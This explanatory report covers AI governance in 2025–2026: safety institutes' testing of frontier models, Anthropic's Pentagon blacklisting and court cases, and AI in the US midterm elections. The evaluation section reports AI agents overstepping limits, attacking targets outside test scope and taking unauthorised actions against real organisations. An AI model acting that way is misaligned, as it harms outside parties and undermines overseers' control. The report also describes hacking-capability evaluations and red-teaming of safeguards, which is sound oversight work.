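AISI said in February 2024 that it would publish only a selection of its results and withhold proprietary or sensitive information. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and the public has seen reports on only a few of its evaluations. Both institutes can write more freely about models that anyone can download. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models, according to AISI.

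A developer that refuses access breaks no law and, at most, breaks a promise. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking safety commitments that it and other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and it faced no penalty.

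A developer can also release a model regardless of what the institutes find. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 paper by the AI Security Institute, describes the science as too immature to certify a model as safe. The institute therefore issues no pass or fail result that a company could defy.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release in April 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI had tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

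The first part of the evaluation consisted of puzzles in which a model had to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The second part simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent.

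The results may overstate the danger because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. The results may also understate the danger, because Mythos's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial system, but a newer version later completed all of AISI's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

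Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would withhold the model, and AISI published its results within about two weeks. The published results therefore could not have caused that decision, although AISI may have shared early findings privately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of AISI's attack simulations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several measures of hacking, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. AISI's results for the two models were comparable, but the companies chose very different terms of release.

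AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported that Astra attacked targets outside the test's limits, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. AISI published the results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so the first customers chose the model without knowing about them. OpenAI based its decision to shelve Astra's successor, reported the same day, on its own tests.

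There is better evidence that government testers have changed safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes specialists who look for weaknesses in the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. Anthropic said the institutes' findings had led it to restructure some safeguards. Both companies had an interest in looking cooperative, but OpenAI's account is specific enough to be credible.

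AISI's tests also carry risks. In the summer of 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. AISI had given the agents internet access, and OpenAI says they had permission to attack only simulated networks. AISI itself disclosed the incident, then tightened its security and published an investigation of the model's behaviour.

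### The June 2026 order and the ban that followed

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the American government a second voluntary route to unreleased models. A classified process selects the models by testing how well they can hack. Participating developers give the government 30 days of early access before releasing a selected model to other "trusted partners". Officials had originally planned 90 days, according to NOTUS.

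By AISI's 2024 estimates, 30 days would be tight. Automated tests take one or two weeks, including the report, and specialists spend another one or two weeks on any worrying result. The most thorough tests, in which experts try to misuse the model, can take several more weeks.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. Congress did not vote on it. The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and decided not to publish it, although only the threshold and the testing process are classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the other parts being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still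 unpublished on 10 September.

Some of the rulebook's contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It appears to leave out models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. The companies that attended the White House briefing have seen the rules, but smaller competitors and voters have not.

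The government has also used compulsion. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to the models (Kahn, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

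The ban changed a release far more clearly than any published evaluation has. It also came close to democratic steering, since a department answerable to an elected president used a legal power. But Congress wrote the export control law for other purposes, and the ban ended before the courts could settle whether it was lawful. Anthropic called the order a possible "misunderstanding" of security flaws in Fable 5. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

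OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners instead, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen Anthropic punished. The think tank, a critic of Trump, warns that a secret process could let a president favour friendly companies.

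Its reading of OpenAI's motives is plausible. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had asked for more government testing, so the company was willing to cooperate anyway. But the paper also opposed letting the testers approve or block a release, so waiting for the government's approval went beyond what OpenAI wanted. It isn't publicly known whether a test result prompted the request.

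### The September promises

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Unlike people who check only a finished model, evaluators inside a company could watch training and internal tests, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. How much the evaluators could achieve would depend on who chose them and whether they could publish their findings without the company's permission.

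On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

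| Arrangement | What developers offer | Who can enforce it | Did an elected body approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agreements | Models for testing and joint research | Nobody has a statutory power to | Parliament has passed no law on access |
| CAISSI's agreements | Tests before and after release | Nobody has a statutory power to | Congress has passed no law on access |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days' early access | Nobody, though officials can use other powers, such as export controls | An elected president signed it; Congress did not vote |
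| White House accord | Internal controls, an auditor, a board committee | Nobody | An elected president signed it; Congress did not vote |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Nobody | No |

General law might still apply to a company that lied about keeping such a promise, though a company that openly withdraws its promise isn't deceiving anyone. If OpenAI advertised that evaluators had access to its models when it had shut them out, California could call that deceptive, as it does with OpenAI's statements about testing.

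### Speed against control

Voluntary access gave governments early experience in testing models. AISI was testing unreleased models by October 2024, less than a year after it opened and almost two years before the European Commission could demand access. Developers may also share more with a government they see as a partner, since a company that expects a fine has a reason to hand over only the minimum and respond through its lawyers.

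The US government's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic have survived in renegotiated form, but the legally binding testing and reporting requirements in Biden's executive order ended when Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* recounts. Those requirements would have been harder to undo if they had been set by statute.

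The drawback of voluntary agreements is that developers decide what officials see, as the Commission found when it asked for access to Mythos. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations after its models broke into real organisations during tests. That may have been prudent, but no law would have stopped Anthropic from halting them to avoid embarrassment.

An institute that depends on developers' goodwill might also soften its findings. The Astra report is some evidence that AISI does not, since AISI published the finding that OpenAI's new flagship model misbehaved more often than earlier ones. But the result came out after the launch, when it could do OpenAI less commercial harm.

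The case for voluntary access was strongest when governments had no testers. Now that they have some, a legal duty to provide models would do less harm to the cooperation that built their expertise. Several bills would create such a duty. OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation before release, once CAISI had the staff to do it. Developers would have to disclose the findings and how they had responded. But if the evaluators missed their deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore reduce the duty to a formality by underfunding CAISI.

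### Anthropic's promise to pause

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

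Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

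The argument about competition is serious, because a pause by one company may only change which company builds the dangerous model first. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made its promise in 2023. It withdrew the promise less than two and a half years later, before ever having to stop development because of it, and no official had a right to object.

Anthropic still took precautions afterwards. It withheld Mythos Preview in April, and in August it reported pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company made these decisions itself, case by case, and could have decided differently under another chief executive or in a worse financial year.

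A promise to embed evaluators may last longer, because it constrains a company little until the evaluators object to something profitable. Amodei's call for the whole industry to coordinate also addresses the reason Anthropic gave in February, since a company can more easily keep a promise that its rivals must keep too. A statute could bind all of them, but California's SB 53 only partly does, because developers can still weaken the frameworks it makes them follow.

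## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

The American government buys AI models as well as testing them. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. In February 2026 the government tried to cut the company off from all federal agencies and military contractors. Two federal courts have since disagreed about how much of the government's action was legal.

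### From a contract clause to a blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the early history, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the company's policy for military customers permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so these limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

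In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

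Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others could take six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that nobody who did business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with the company.

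The Pentagon issued the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation under review there. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed the company's financial loss against having a court manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.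 In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November.

### The powers the government used or threatened

| Power | Legal basis | Ordinary purpose | Courts' view of its use here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | General procurement law | Buying what the government needs | Lin: the Pentagon may choose its suppliers |
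| Exclusion from all federal agencies | Trump's order cited none | Agencies exclude firms for misconduct, normally after notice | Lin: unlawful retaliation, without due process |
| Ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | None | None | Lin: beyond Hegseth's powers |
| Supply-chain designation, defence statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Keeping saboteurs out of military systems | Lin: unlawful |
| Supply-chain designation, 2018 act | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Keeping compromised technology out of federal systems | D.C. Circuit: lawful, by two votes to one |
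| Defense Production Act | Statute of 1950 | Putting defence orders first | No ruling, because Hegseth only threatened to use it |

Lin never questioned the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, and her orders did not require it to buy anything. She wrote in March that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Associated Press, 2026).

Trump's order went well beyond a customer's decision to change supplier, because it covered agencies with no military role, such as the housing finance regulator, and gave Anthropic no chance to respond. Lin found that officials wanted to punish the company for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied partly on the officials' own words, including Michael's risk assessment, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the danger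 had grown. But she rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority.

Hegseth's ban on contractors was the broadest measure. Taken literally, it would have stopped a company that made boots for the army from using Claude to write advertisements. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this.

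Congress passed the defence statute in 2010, when it feared that foreign suppliers might plant faults in military technology. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that it was aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress required. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but his six identical letters contained no such explanation. Under Pentagon regulations, an intelligence official should have assessed the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did so instead, one working day after Hegseth had announced the result.

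The 2018 act is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, replied that this makes every government contractor a potential security risk. The reply has some force, at least for AI, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show that excluding a company was necessary for national security, but courts seldom second-guess such judgements.

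Because the statutes differ, both courts could be right about the law, but they also disagreed about the facts. Lin accepted evidence that Anthropic could not alter Claude once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. Lin discussed one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

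The majority's worry about updates is reasonable, since tests can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. But the worry applies equally to OpenAI and Google, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic differed in that officials said they no longer trusted it.

The courts also disagreed about why that trust was lost. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. That explanation is more plausible for the exclusion from Pentagon work, the only measure that court was reviewing, than for the ban on sales to a housing regulator.

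Although the government lost before Lin, the D.C. Circuit's ruling still allows it to require military contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors and its business with civilian agencies.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before its other work. Trump used it in 2020 to speed up ventilator production. Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it for the reporting duties that Trump later revoked.

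Hegseth's threat to make a developer supply a model without its usual restrictions was new. Under existing regulations, a company may reject a compulsory order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the company does not supply what the buyer wants. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term and that a Claude retrained for autonomous weapons was a product it did not make. The government could have answered that terms of sale cover only matters such as price and delivery, and that it was asking for the model Anthropic already supplied. The outcome would have been uncertain, and a government loss would have weakened the threat against every other developer.

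Lin treated the threat as evidence of bad faith, because the act would have made Anthropic essential to national security just as Hegseth was preparing to call it a danger. This inference is not conclusive, since a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, which is a real problem for a military that depends on it. It is harder to explain why Michael still expected to sign a contract the day after the designation.

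### Two claims to democratic authority

The government mainly argues that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the people would determine the military's destiny, "not unelected tech executives". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

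Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025 supports this objection. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could hardly wait for the company's answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

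By relying on the word "lawful", the government's argument assumes that legislators have already settled which uses are acceptable. But for both of the uses that Anthropic prohibits, they have left much of that decision to the executive. Federal agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, and AI makes it far easier to combine them into a profile of someone's life. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require court orders for many such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. The main rule on human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the officials who want to use a model would therefore set many of the limits on its use.

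Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. If so, Anthropic's two prohibitions would have restricted little that the military wanted to do at the time. The dispute was mostly about who would decide borderline cases later, such as whether a particular search of purchased data counted as mass surveillance.

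Anthropic has no electoral mandate to decide such cases either. Its executives wrote the limits and can change them, as they changed the company's promise to pause development that same week. Its better argument is that declining to sell something is not governing, because the Pentagon could buy another model and Congress could write its own rules. Not every frontier developer refused the same uses. If they all had, the argument would be weaker, since a handful of companies would then be setting military policy.

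Anthropic also claimed that Congress had not authorised the pressure. It is right about the ban on contractors, but on the designations it has won under one statute and lost under the other. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought that Congress had passed the 2018 act to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. She objected that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority relied on the act's text and noted that the definition at issue does not mention foreigners or adversaries. Courts usually give a law's wording more weight than what legislators had in mind.

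Congress did not ask for more information after it received Hegseth's inadequate letters. The government took this as a sign that the omissions were harmless. Lin disagreed, because nobody could know what the committees would have done with the explanation they were owed. Even so, Congress had a formal chance to question the secretary and does not seem to have used it. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, but reporting rules would not settle who decides how the military may use a model.

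Anthropic had wide support in the D.C. Circuit. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and the technology industry's trade associations. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities, although their employers stood to gain Anthropic's business. Many of these supporters probably worried less about Claude than about what a future secretary might do to them. Anthropic is the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

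### Who depended on whom

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The military found Claude much harder to drop. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, after 18 months of vetting for its security clearance. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign against Iran in late March. Trump showed how much the military needed Anthropic when he threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help during the six-month transition.

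This dependence grew in April, when Anthropic offered the government Mythos, the model it was withholding from the public. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. The government was therefore adopting Anthropic's newest model while defending the claim that the company might sabotage its systems.

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract itself, which was worth at most $100 million a year. But it estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's maximum yearly value. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but the government offered no evidence against the figures. More than 100 business customers contacted the company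 with concerns about the measures. One partner switched to a rival's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The government's undisputed power to end its contract with Anthropic therefore gave it little leverage over the company. Its most damaging threat was to Anthropic's business with everyone else, and much of that threat rested on Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company, which had no legal basis.

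The Pentagon also had alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. The parts of the agreement that OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and tied its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI said it would also keep control of its own technical safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Amodei was not a neutral judge, but OpenAI does seem to have accepted the principle that Anthropic refused, that the law should set the limits. As with Google and Project Maven, Anthropic's refusal affected who supplied the military more than what the military could do.

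### Whether officials steered Anthropic

The officials were answerable to an elected president, but steering also requires that they have a lawful power and that the developer change its conduct. The blacklisting has not made Anthropic drop either of the disputed prohibitions, though the company lost its Pentagon business by keeping them. Courts have so far left only one of the measures against Anthropic in place, and the full D.C. Circuit could still overturn that one.

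Ordinary bargaining achieved more. In 2025 Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions because a large customer asked it to, and it would probably have kept them otherwise. Hegseth's January 2026 order extended the demand to every company that wanted to sell AI to the Pentagon. If OpenAI accepted terms it would not have offered on its own, the government steered it through procurement without needing threats. Drafts of its contract with the Pentagon would help show whether this happened, but they are not public.

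People can agree on these facts and still disagree about how democratic the government's actions were. Some think that control of the armed forces belongs to the elected president, that a supplier obstructs democracy by setting conditions on lawful operations, and that the courts should interfere as little as possible. Others think that a president has only the powers that Congress and the Constitution give him, and that punishing a critic is undemocratic whoever won the election. Some safety advocates would add that the Pentagon was pushing a developer to loosen its limits. That is a reason to think the policy unwise, but elected governments can steer companies towards bad policies as well as good ones. If the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act stands, a later president could use it to exclude a developer for training its models with too few limits.

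## The 2026 elections and the plans of the new Congress

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about questions Congress had left open, such as when an agency may buy and combine Americans' personal data. On 3 November 2026, voters elected Democratic majorities in both houses of the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Voters cannot direct an AI developer themselves, so they have to care enough about AI to choose candidates who will regulate it. Those candidates then have to win, agree with one another and pass laws despite a president who opposes most new rules.

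### What Americans say they want

In an AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast".

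In March, 51 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was advancing faster than they had expected, which shows surprise but not necessarily disapproval. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about regulation in June and July, 68 per cent said there was "too little", as did 58 per cent of Republicans. The overall figure was 65 per cent in February and March, so most people already wanted more regulation months before the Hugging Face attack.

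Far fewer want AI stopped altogether. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a mid-September poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. The two results are compatible because a conditional pause sounds temporary. Together they suggest that a politician can safely promise to slow AI down but would take a risk by promising to end it.

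Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. In December 2025 Fox News found them split between the tech industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent). In the September AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither, which gives that last group little reason to switch parties over the issue.

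### How much AI affected the vote

In October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The AP Voter Poll then surveyed about 100,000 people who voted (Los Angeles Times, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows*, 2026). NBC News ran a separate exit poll. The table groups the results by answer.

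| Answer | AI | Prices or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most important issues | 35% (AP-NORC) | 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living (AP-NORC) |
| A "crucial" factor | 23% (NBC); about 25% (AP Voter Poll) | About 50% for high prices (AP Voter Poll) |
| A "crucial" or "major" factor | 56% (NBC) | About 90% for the cost of living (AP Voter Poll) |

Campaigners for AI regulation quote the 56 per cent figure. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) uses it to argue that AI should be central to the Senate's choice of a new leader. The figure is accurate, but the cost of living scored far higher on the same scale. Hickok and Rotenberg say the NBC question covered "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. Some of the 56 per cent may therefore have been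 thinking about their electricity bills rather than escaped AI agents.

AI probably helped some Democrats, but no poll shows that it won them Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. About four in ten voters wanted to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), and they had many reasons besides AI.

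Local ballot measures are clearer evidence of voters' views, since people could vote on data centres without choosing a party. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 measures in ten states, of which the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Hickok and Rotenberg count 47 measures, of which the industry lost 46. Some of the measures were only advisory, and even an outright ban on a data centre does not change how its owner tests models elsewhere.

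The coming vote changed some officials' behaviour. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. After Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, it shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said his policy was a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium on data centre construction.

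Congress may respond in the same way. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters. AI or data centres were picked by 6 per cent, and inflation by 93 per cent. After November, more staff may believe that legislators can lose votes over AI, and that belief could affect what Congress does even if most voters had other priorities.

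### Alex Bores and the super PACs

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, his state's law on frontier developers. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a part of Manhattan where the Democratic primary was likely to decide the seat. He called for mandatory incident reports, independent safety tests and a possible kill switch. His opponents included super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate.

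The largest industry-backed super PAC was Leading the Future, which hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες* describes as a $100 million group. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* lists the main outside spending on Alex Bores' race.

| Spender | Aim | Amount | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | Over $8 million | Funders include the investment firm a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and Perplexity |
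| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Elect Bores | Over $13 million | The Public First network, which Anthropic funds indirectly |
| You Can Push Back | Elect Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | Elect Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement |
| Michael Bloomberg | Elect Micah Lasher | At least $10 million | New York's former mayor |

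The AI groups alone spent more than $27 million. Bores lost the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 35 per cent to 39 per cent with most of the votes counted.

Leading the Future's spending may not have caused Bores's defeat. Lasher had worked for both the retiring congressman and Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. On the betting market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31 per cent on the eve of the vote, while Lasher's rose from 61 to 68 per cent. Both men may simply have gained as other candidates in a crowded field faded, though some people take Bores's rise as a sign that the attacks backfired by making him famous.

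The voters also did not clearly reject AI regulation. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres and promised to resist the government's use of AI for mass surveillance. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race. AI safety groups outspent the industry by more than two to one and still failed to elect their best-known candidate. Independent polls had that candidate nine points behind in April and within four points in May, when some had him ahead. He lost by four points, although much of the money on his side arrived late in the race.

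Leading the Future may have opposed Bores more to frighten other legislators than to win one seat. He was the only candidate it had opposed by then. Transformer compares this strategy with that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, when he lost. The deterrent effect is hard to measure because there is no record of legislators deciding not to sponsor a bill. The spending has not deterred everyone. Illinois enacted compulsory audits a month after Bores lost, and Brown won a Senate seat in November after attacking his opponent's support for data centre tax breaks.

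Money from frontier developers or their executives reached both sides of the race. Supporters of strict regulation may be glad that Anthropic's money helped Bores, but a candidate who wins with that help may find it harder to regulate Anthropic. Voters would also struggle to tell a dispute about public safety from a contest between two companies.

### What Democrats can do alone

From January, Democrats can hold hearings, demand documents, issue subpoenas and choose which bills come to a vote, all without Republican support. They can therefore block any bill to override state AI laws by not bringing it to a vote.

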